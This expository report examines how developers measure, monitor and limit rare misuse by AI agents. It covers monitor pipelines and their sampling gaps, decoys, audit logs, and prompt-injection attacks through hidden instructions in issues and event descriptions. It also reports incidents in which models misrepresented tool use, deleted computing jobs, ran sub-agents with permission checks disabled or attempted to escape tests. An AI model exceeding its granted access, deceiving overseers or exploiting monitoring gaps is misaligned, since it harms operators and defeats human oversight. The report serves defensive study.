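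Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's older tests with difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests were right 54% of the time.

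The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they used software they had updated after the model's release. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than assuming that rates would not change, but it was no more accurate overall. It did best where rates had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

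The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

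Agents make this harder because their next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using 120,000 runs by its employees' coding agents. At first, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator was also given the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

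Deployment simulation still relies on counting, so it has the same difficulty with very rare events. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it can measure this way at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would miss a failure that happens once in 10 million about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as importance sampling does.

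### Misuse that takes several steps

Some misuse requires a series of successes, such as finding a credential, getting into a server and copying data out. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent at a point where the earlier steps are already done. A clean record then means that the agent failed every time at every step.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what a clean record implies about an agent that can keep trying. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four steps, the agent has a chance *p* of passing each step on each try, and it gets *B* tries in total across all steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*⁴. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes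 in total, and the chance is roughly (*Bp*)⁴/24. These approximations hold when success is rare. Doubling the number of tries then doubles the chance of finishing if the agent has to start over after each failure, but multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

The paper applies this method to a published test from 2024, in which two early Gemini models each failed ten times at each of four steps. An operator might want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task across all its attempts. If each failure erases all progress, the operator can allow up to 169 attempts by a simple formula, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the operator can allow only 10.

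Agents can often keep their progress, since files, accounts and stolen passwords may outlast a failed attempt. They can also pass it on, as one agent did to later ones in AISI's July exercise. Resetting the environment after every run therefore affects how much a clean record proves, provided that nothing useful survives elsewhere.

The calculation assumes that an agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This can be false if the steps share a hidden cause of success. Suppose two steps both succeed whenever a certain misconfigured server is reachable, which is 1% of the time, and fail otherwise. The chance of passing both is then 1%, not the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the results of separate tests. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its attempts, or if the prepared positions are harder than those it would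 reach by itself. The calculation also assumes that no route skips a step.

### When test conditions and real use differ

All of these methods assume that the tested conditions resemble those of use, as does the simple formula for clean runs. Jones and colleagues draw their small and large sets of queries from the same source, and Williams and colleagues assume that next month's conversations will be like last month's. Kaur shows that without this assumption, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in use. A model might fail only in situations that make up a tiny part of the test but nearly all of the real work.

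Suppose an agent has handled 10,000 issues from trusted colleagues without an incident. The repository then opens to the public, and 1% of new issues contain hidden instructions that the agent always obeys. Its failure rate is now 1%, more than 30 times the upper limit implied by its record. A longer record from the same colleagues would not have revealed this risk.

Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for whatever the test left out. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who do not adjust their queries to the model's answers, and they acknowledge that real ones may. New access is a problem even without an attacker, because old conversations cannot show how a model would use a tool that did not exist yet. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to a sudden change in what a model can access. If a model recognises tests, more test runs may measure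 only how it behaves when tested.

Operators can partly check whether a clean record still applies to an agent's current work. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers ordinary users but not attackers, whose prompts might be much closer to the test sets. An operator could compare an agent's recent tasks, inputs and permissions with those in its clean record, and count only the opportunities that still match. Monitoring live traffic may reveal differences that nobody anticipated. When the operator installs a new model, the count of clean opportunities should restart from zero unless separate evidence shows that the new model behaves like the old one.

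## Can monitoring find misuse that happens very rarely?

A run counts as clean if nobody noticed misuse in it, so a clean record is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. Monitors can catch some rare misuse, but reviewers usually have to pick it out from a much larger number of false alarms.

The misuse may come from a person, such as a customer who uses a model to plan a break-in, or from an agent that does something its user did not authorise. Developers look for both in roughly the same way:

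1. Software logs what the user asked, what the model wrote and which tools it called.
2. A cheap first filter reads all or some of the logs and flags anything suspicious.
3. A stronger model, or a slower process, reads the flagged cases and discards most of them.
4. People review what is left.
5. The developer responds, for example by closing an account, undoing an agent's changes or searching for similar cases.

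Some monitors step in before any harm is done. Anthropic built one after its cybersecurity incidents. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. But each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. If a blocking monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of tool calls, a harmless task with 100 calls has about a 10% chance of being cut short. Monitors that read logs afterwards can raise more false alarms without interrupting work, but they cannot recall a sent email or restore a deleted database that had no backup.

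### Nine cases among ten thousand flags

Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, of which 10 are harmful. The first filter catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a flagged run has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being harmful. Most flags are false because harmless runs are so much more common, but the filter is still very useful, since the chance for a run picked at random is one in a million.

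A second reader can shorten the list. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for its model Mythos Preview gives some idea of how well this works. Researchers planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage of monitoring passed on four of them. Overall, that stage discarded 95% of what the first stage had flagged. The table applies those rates to the example, once for the second reader and again for a hypothetical third reader.

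| Stage | Harmful runs left | Harmless runs left | Chance that a remaining run is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the first filter | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| After the second reader | 7.2 | 500 | 1 in 70 |
| After a third reader | 5.8 | 25 | 1 in 5 |

People could easily read the remaining 31 runs, but by then the pipeline would have lost more than four of the ten harmful ones. The real losses could be larger. Because there were only five planted transcripts, the second stage's true pass rate could be as low as 28%, which would leave only two or three harmful runs after that stage. The table also assumes that the readers make independent mistakes, but reasoning that misleads one model may well mislead another, as the Mythos 5 incident suggests.

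An operator may not need to catch every case, because one confirmed case can prompt a search for the rest. If each of ten harmful runs has a 20% chance of reaching a reviewer, the chance that at least one does is 89%. With only one harmful run, the chance is 20%.

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably give monitors more than one chance to catch it, but this argument is weakest for very rare misuse. If a model acts with the same probability at each of many opportunities, the chance that it acts exactly once is at most about 37%, so it is more likely to act either never or at least twice. However, much of that remaining probability comes from cases where it never acts. At the probability that makes a single act most likely, the model has a 37% chance of never acting, a 37% chance of acting once and a 26% chance of acting more than once. If it acts at all, there is therefore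 a 58% chance that it acts only once, and that chance rises as the probability of acting at each opportunity falls.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's April update reports that its two first-stage monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of the internal traffic they read, about ten times the rate in the example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how AI companies pass work from people to AI, uses more recent disclosures and reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. The April percentages cover only traffic that the monitors read, which may explain part of the difference. The paper also reports that people review about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, or about one in 2,000. Some of the unreviewed ones may contain real but minor misbehaviour.

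*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calculates that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding-agent runs go to further review, or 100 to 1,000 runs in 10 million. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes checks that evaluators could make on developers' safeguards, cites OpenAI's statement that monitoring fails to cover less than 0.1% of traffic. Even so, 0.1% of 10 million runs is 10,000. This gap matters little if harmful runs are spread evenly, but they may be concentrated in unusual set-ups, which monitoring is also likely to leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that high coverage of one kind of activity can leave important gaps elsewhere.

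Anthropic's monitoring coverage varies widely by type of traffic. The rates below are from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that 186-page document on the security blog ai.rud.is.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Response | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response | 5% |
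| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic samples individual exchanges with the model, so longer runs are more likely to be sampled at least once. At a rate of 0.2%, a monitor would read at least one exchange from 86% of runs with 1,000 exchanges, but from only 4% of runs with 20. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents, but did not give the new rates.

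Anthropic's description of its pipeline does not include the usual delay between an action and its detection. That delay varied widely in the 2026 incidents. AISI noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, the last day of a hacking exercise that began on 25 July, while Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

Human review can also miss cases. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

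### Misuse by people

A person who misuses a model has to ask it for something, so a filter can sometimes catch the misuse before the model answers. But a series of requests can be harmful even if each one looks innocent. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use customers' stolen accounts or keys against those same customers, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

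Developers publicly report some of the misuse they catch. In a September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The cases show that certain kinds of misuse happen and that Anthropic can detect them, but because they were selected, they don't show how common misuse is or what share of it escapes detection. Similarly, a rise in banned accounts could mean more misuse or better monitoring.

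A monitor may also raise no flags because it is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off flag logging, so nothing reached review. A later scan flagged 1,197 cases. According to ai.rud.is, 62 flagged transcripts did not come from authorised tests of the model's defences, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

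That is fairly reassuring, although the scan could cover only the transcripts Anthropic had kept. The gap might have been easy to notice earlier. If the filters normally flagged even one exchange in a million, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 133 flags. Zero flags should have prompted someone to check whether the filters were on.

### How many cases do monitors miss?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people check flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Random samples work well for common mistakes but poorly for rare ones. In the example, the first filter misses one harmful run among almost 10 million unflagged runs. If reviewers read 3,000 of those at random and find nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged runs, or nearly 10,000, could still be harmful. Reviewers can do better by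 reading more of the riskiest kinds of run, as long as they weight the results to match the real mix of work.

Planted cases measure the catch rate more directly, but only for the kinds of misuse that testers think of. In Anthropic's April tests, a first-stage monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had chosen for recklessness or security risks. Seven transcripts are too few to establish a catch rate, but the two misses are a reason not to assume that real cases are as easy to catch as synthetic ones.

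Anthropic also found real cases that its second stage had missed. Mythos Preview had twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how many true cases they miss as a result.

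Operators can test human reviewers in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests planting known bad outputs among the cases that people review and recording how many they catch. It also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without a limit, an operator who made a monitor more sensitive could catch less misuse, because the extra cases would tire reviewers until they approved almost everything.

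### What an audit record needs

Monitors and investigators depend on what the software recorded. The August risk report describes another agent that deleted many jobs, this time outside the monitoring system. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log had given it an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted the jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

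A log of tool calls would have helped, but the record needs at least four more kinds of entry to show what the agents could have done and did not do.

| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Permissions in force at each step | Which access the agent held while it was doing something else |
| Delegation | Which permissions a sub-agent received, and from whom |
| Denied calls | What the agent tried to do but could not |
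| Changes of scope | When a permission began, widened, narrowed or expired, and who changed it |

The record should include changes of scope even if it already lists the permissions at each step. If an agent gains write access after one call and loses it before the next, snapshots taken at those two calls will not show that it had access.

The record that Shah and Kathrotia propose covers much of this. It lists the permission and approval behind each action, who or what acted, and how many times the agent has already used that approval. When an agent delegates work, the software records the permissions passed on and checks that they do not exceed the agent's own. A refused call would appear as a failed check. Each entry also contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry, so later tampering is detectable.

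In tests, investigators using the full record traced 98.3% of planted faults to the step that caused them. That fell to 65% when the record omitted who acted, under what authority, and from which saved state.

Better records can also reduce false alarms. In the replay of old agent logs that Shah and Kathrotia cite, general safety rules caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and times. At that rate, 10 million harmless runs would produce almost 3 million false alarms, more than any team could review.

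### Decoys

A decoy is a resource that no legitimate task needs, such as a fake password or an invented customer list. The operator leaves it where an intruder or a straying agent might find it and sets an alarm that goes off if anyone uses it. Because ordinary work rarely involves the decoy, the alarm can be much more precise than a filter that judges ordinary activity. Suppose two of the ten harmful runs use a decoy, along with one in every million harmless runs. Reviewers would receive about 12 alarms, two of them real.

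PocketOS's coding agent searched unrelated files for a credential and then deleted the company's data. A decoy token in one of those files could have set off an alarm before any damage, but only if the agent had tried it before the real one.

The other eight harmful runs in the example never touch the decoy. Decoys are especially bad at catching an agent that misuses access its job requires, such as by emailing a confidential report to the wrong person. They can also flag agents that have done nothing wrong. An agent asked to look for leaked passwords should find the fake one, so an alarm triggered by a login attempt will be more informative than one triggered by opening the file.

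A model may also recognise a decoy as a test. Anthropic ran a few small simulations, called honeypots, that gave a model acting as a monitor the chance to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but cautioned that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

An unused decoy, such as a fake password, is evidence of good behaviour only if agents came across it. The operator can treat each run in which an agent read the password as one opportunity for misuse, but only for misuse of that kind.

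### Cost and privacy

Full logging takes fairly little storage and time, at least for text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand recorded events needs about half a megabyte for audit entries, so a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte. That excludes the full transcripts, which the software has to store separately. Screenshots can add hundreds of megabytes or more to a single run. Their software wrote most kinds of entry in around 12 to 22 millionths of a second each.

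Reading the logs with a capable model costs far more than writing them. That is a good reason to read only a sample, but a weaker reason to store only a sample, because evaluators can't go back and search logs they didn't keep. Anthropic had kept its old transcripts, so it could search 481 million of them after its incidents.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Agents' transcripts can contain private messages, medical details and company secrets, and a store of them would attract thieves. Some customers have agreements with Anthropic that it will keep none of their data. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect misuse that spans many requests. Those customers would lose some privacy in exchange for protection they may not want.

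Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing some identifiers as keyed hashes, so an investigator can see that two entries refer to the same thing without learning what it is. They would keep the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. Hashing protects identifiers well, but a monitor cannot judge from a hash whether a message was harmful.

A sensible compromise would be to delete most content fairly soon but keep records of permissions, delegation and refused calls for much longer. These records reveal less about people, and investigators need them to reconstruct unused access. Deleting content early would still destroy some evidence. For example, Anthropic could not have found the January incident in August if it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days.

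### Access that leaves no trace

Monitors detect events, so they can't reveal access that nobody has used. For example, an alarm on outgoing traffic could have revealed the faulty test networks only after an agent connected to the internet.

Recording permissions at each step only partly closes this gap, because the record omits access nobody knows about, such as the PocketOS token's power to delete data.

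Many organisations do not yet even record everything their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI.

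When software outside the agent enforces a list of what the agent may access, an operator can compare that list with the logs. The operator still has to check that the list is accurate by inspecting the agent's credentials and network connections, and by trying actions that should fail.

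## How should unused access count in a judgement of risk?

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its coding assistant keep the classic GitHub token. The assistant has summarised issues for months and never used a write tool. One manager judges the risk by the worst thing the token allows. Another wants to know how likely that is. A colleague suggests replacing the token so that nobody has to work that out. All three may agree on every fact about the assistant and still reach different decisions.

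### Assume the worst, estimate the odds or remove the access

Evaluators who take the worst-case view assume that an agent will use everything it can reach, and they judge the deployment by the most harmful result. The main reason to take this view is that evaluators can study access more reliably than motives. Stix and colleagues take this approach in their work on how people might lose control of AI systems. They focus on a system's surroundings, affordances and permissions because they think researchers understand capabilities and propensities too poorly. They recommend that operators consider every action an affordance could enable, along with its bad consequences, and then limit the affordance as far as is feasible. A worst-case judgement also still holds when the model changes, because it doesn't depend on the model's skill or restraint. It also fits how attackers behave, since they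 look for the most damaging outcome instead of picking one at random.

An evaluator makes a weighted estimate by multiplying each possible loss by its probability, which depends on how often the agent has an opportunity, how likely it is to try (its propensity) and how likely the attempt is to succeed (its ability). The argument for weighting is that possibility alone is a poor guide to action. Any pilot could crash the plane, but airlines let pilots fly because crashes are so unlikely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes a similar approach to the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the key findings cover means, motive and opportunity. "Means" refers to the harmful actions agents could take, so it combines ability and access.

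Removal means taking away any access the task does not need. The agent's ability and propensity to misuse that access then no longer matter. Removal also reduces the risk, whereas the other two approaches only describe it. Issuing a fine-grained token takes a few minutes, while measuring propensity well could take thousands of test runs.

### The coding assistant in numbers

All figures in this example and in the table are illustrative. The assistant does 1,000 jobs a year with the classic token. In 20 of them, a vague request or a failed tool gives it some reason to delete code it should leave alone. In another five, an outsider has hidden an instruction in an issue. The outsider asks for private code in four of these jobs and for a security flaw in the company's payment software in the fifth.

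| Outcome | Occasions a year | Chance that the agent tries | Chance that it succeeds | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes code unprompted | 20 | 0.1% | 100% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Publishes private code | 4 | 1% | 100% | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Plants a flaw in the payment software | 1 | 1% | 2% | $5,000,000 | $1,000 |

The token is a $5 million risk on the worst-case view, but the weighted estimate is $22,000 a year. A read-only token limited to one repository would bring all three rows to zero, because the assistant could not change code or post it anywhere on GitHub unless it found another credential.

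Suppose the company moves the assistant to a newer model that would succeed in planting the flaw 60% of the time. The worst case is still $5 million, and removal still brings the total to zero, but the weighted estimate rises to $51,000 and the payment software overtakes private code as the largest item.

Both estimates assume that the agent obeys 1% of hidden instructions. The next table shows what happens if that input is wrong.

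| Chance that the agent obeys a hidden instruction | Expected loss a year, old model | Expected loss a year, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3,100 | $6,000 |
| 1% | $22,000 | $51,000 |
| 5% | $106,000 | $251,000 |

The upgrade roughly doubles the estimate in each row, but moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies it by 34 for the old model and 42 for the new one. Doubling any input for an outcome doubles its expected loss, but propensity affects the estimate most because the company knows least about it. If the company planted 59 hidden instructions and the agent obeyed none, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

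The company would also have to repeat those tests on the new model, which might follow hidden instructions more often or less often than the old one. If the old model follows 1% of them and the new one 0.1%, the upgrade cuts the expected loss from $22,000 to $6,000, even though the new model is far better at planting flaws.

The same numbers can be used to work out when removal is worth its cost. Suppose narrower tokens interrupt 150 jobs a year, and each interruption takes $20 of a programmer's time, for a total of $3,000. Keeping the classic token is then cheaper only if the old model obeys less than about 0.1% of hidden instructions, or the new model less than 0.04%. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need to run about 3,100 tests of the old model, or 7,500 of the new one, without the model obeying a single hidden instruction. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit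 of removal, because some of the risk returns whenever the programmer restores write access for a job that needs it.

An average can also hide the size of a rare loss. With the new model, the company has only a 0.6% chance each year of a flaw in its payment software, but a small company might not survive losing $5 million. Such a company could reasonably give that loss more weight than it gets in the average.

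### When the worst case rules out nearly everything

A company that judged risk by the worst case alone probably couldn't use coding agents. Chen and colleagues audited three of them and found that every setting that kept shell access left more than 500 of the 599 outcomes they listed reachable. Judging by the worst case also means rating a careful model the same as a reckless one, which gives an operator no reason to choose the careful one.

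Parkinson and colleagues adopt a narrower rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which forbids combinations of access. In a single session, an agent may have at most two of these three: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing things. In the repository example, a stranger's issue is untrusted input, a private repository contains sensitive data, and a public pull request can carry that data out. The classic token allows all three together, which made Invariant Labs' attack possible.

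The rule is based on worst-case assumptions about the agent but still lets it do useful work. It would not prevent every loss in the example, because an agent can delete code after a vague request from its own user, without any untrusted input. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also allow outright bans on single operations, such as deleting a repository.

### Relying on what a model cannot do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a weighted estimate, with words in place of most of the numbers. Its assessment of whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment has separate claims about ability, propensity and safeguards. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the models have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat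 likely" to mitigate a catastrophe if the models did have such misalignment. The Next Web reported that the company rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

METR's best guess in its October review was that the risk was indeed low. But Jurkovic and colleagues attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication.

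Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which makes a finding of low risk weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider is 80% sure that the risk is low, and that the methods would give a "low" result 95% of the time if the risk was low and 60% of the time if it was higher. A "low" result should then raise the outsider's confidence only to 86%. If the methods missed a higher risk just 10% of the time, the same result should raise it to 97%.

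An advantage of arguing from inability is that it doesn't require measuring propensity. If an agent almost never succeeds at something, the expected loss from it is small however often the agent tries. In the repository example, the old model's 2% success rate protects the payment software in this way. It doesn't protect against the other two losses, because deleting or publishing code takes almost no skill.

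The argument also requires an upper limit on ability, but most tests establish only a lower limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit. METR still judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and make poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. Those observations are reasonable grounds for a judgement, but they are much weaker evidence than a demonstrated limit.

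Claims that AI models cannot do AI research have become harder to defend during 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

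An operator should therefore record which access is safe only because the agent lacks the ability to do harm with it, and review that access before every upgrade. For the coding assistant, that would be write access to the payment software. Without such a record, the company could install the new model and keep the token without noticing that the main protection was gone.

Better measurements of an agent's propensity to cause harm would make operators less dependent on its inability to do so. However, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more powerful AI systems would work against human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra objects that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

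### What removal costs

An operator can remove unneeded access only after someone predicts which access the task requires. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, used a language model to make this prediction. The model receives the user's request and a list of the available tools, and writes a plan of which tools the task requires. The plan also specifies details such as the recipient of a message and the order of the steps, where the request makes them clear. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's tool calls against the plan.

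The model writes the plan before the agent reads any outside text, so a hidden instruction cannot add steps to it. In one test, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the software blocks the email.

Shavit replayed logs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o working on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. On 76 test tasks, hidden instructions had succeeded in 45.7% of the attacked runs, and the full check would have reduced this to 3.3%. But at least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had omitted, and the full check flagged 40% of all harmless tasks.

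Most of the protection came from the list of permitted tools, which by itself cut attack success to 10.2% and blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks. Rules about the order of steps added little security for the trouble they caused. Shavit struck a better balance by dropping those rules and letting the agent look up the user's own data freely. This version blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged about 17% more for review, while 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step. It relies on the assumption that an attack does its damage when the agent writes or sends something, so it would miss a leak through lookups alone.

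These figures may overstate how many tasks users would lose, because a replay counts a blocked task as a failure, while a live agent might finish it with the tools it still has. In AgentDojo's own live tests of the same agent, a filter that chose the tools in advance cut attack success to 6.5% without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed. The replay may also overstate the protection, because a live agent might find another route after a block.

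The 93% reduction was measured on an older agent that was easier to fool, and a newer agent may have less need of this protection against known attacks. When Shavit tried the same kind of attack on a live agent using GPT-5.2, it failed in all 20 runs, so the check had nothing to prevent. That result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 14%, and the runs covered only ten tasks and one style of attack.

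Users could approve whatever the plan leaves out. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's figure that users approved 93% of permission prompts, which makes user approval look like weak protection. The figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because if five requests in every 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. It also doesn't show how many of the five harmful requests users would approve, which is the important number. If they approve harmful requests as readily as the rest, four or five will get through.

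Shavit also tried a reasoning model as the reviewer. It allowed 23 of 73 harmless calls that the full check had flagged, but only one of 238 malicious ones. The reviewer never saw the results of tool calls, which kept most hidden text away from it. An attacker could still place text in a call's arguments, and Shavit did not test attacks designed to fool the reviewer.

Parkinson and colleagues propose lending access to agents. An agent would start with a small baseline and could borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan would expire, and would be deducted from a budget that gradually refills. They suggest weighting the deductions 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Deductions would also grow as a session approached a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, they would be multiplied by 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and by 3 when two are,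 and the agent could not borrow the third however much budget it had left.

These properties would stay with the session after a loan of access expired, because the agent might remember what it had read. If the coding assistant had read an issue filed by a stranger and then some private code, it could not borrow write access to fix a build until its owner started a new session. This would be safer than the classic token, but it would interrupt an ordinary sequence of jobs.

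No evidence from deployment supports the proposal. Earlier researchers designed priced access for people, and some expected users to save their budgets to avoid an audit. An agent does not fear audits, so software would have to enforce the budget. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether an agent would use the prices reliably. The closest evidence is mixed. In the tool-choice tests, showing Qwen3.5-397B a cost beside each tool mostly delayed its use of stronger ones. But those costs were only labels, whereas an agent that had spent a real budget would have its next request refused.

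Removal also fails if the access is still there. Anthropic believed its cybersecurity tests had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Stix and colleagues add that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, so an operator may have to control who can restore access.

### Duties that apply before any harm

In some regulated industries, unused access can be a violation even if no one expects the agent to misuse it. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system of agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents used service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people. These accounts had far more permissions than any single task required, because the institution's access system had no process for limiting an account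 to one agent's job.

Access reviews then found permissions that no role could justify, because the company's role-based system was designed for employees with defined duties, which the agents did not have. Guda and colleagues treat this as a control failure that leads to adverse audit findings even if no attack has occurred. A perfect record of identity checks would not have helped, since the reviewers were asking why the accounts had those permissions.

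Guda and colleagues connect such reviews to a US rule on safeguarding customers' financial data and to SOC 2 audits, a common check on a company's security controls. US credit law also requires a lender that turns an applicant down to give the reasons it actually used. If a hidden instruction changed the outcome, the stated reasons could be wrong, and the lender could be in breach even if the applicant suffered no further harm. The main US guidance on model risk for banks, which regulators revised in April 2026, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

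The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to let people oversee and stop them, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. Stix and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models classes loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate. According to CSET, developers must examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. On that reading, a developer could not rely on a poor test score if it had made little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or had tested the model without the tools it would have when deployed.

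California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. That duty begins when something has gone wrong, so it would not apply to a token that an agent has never misused.
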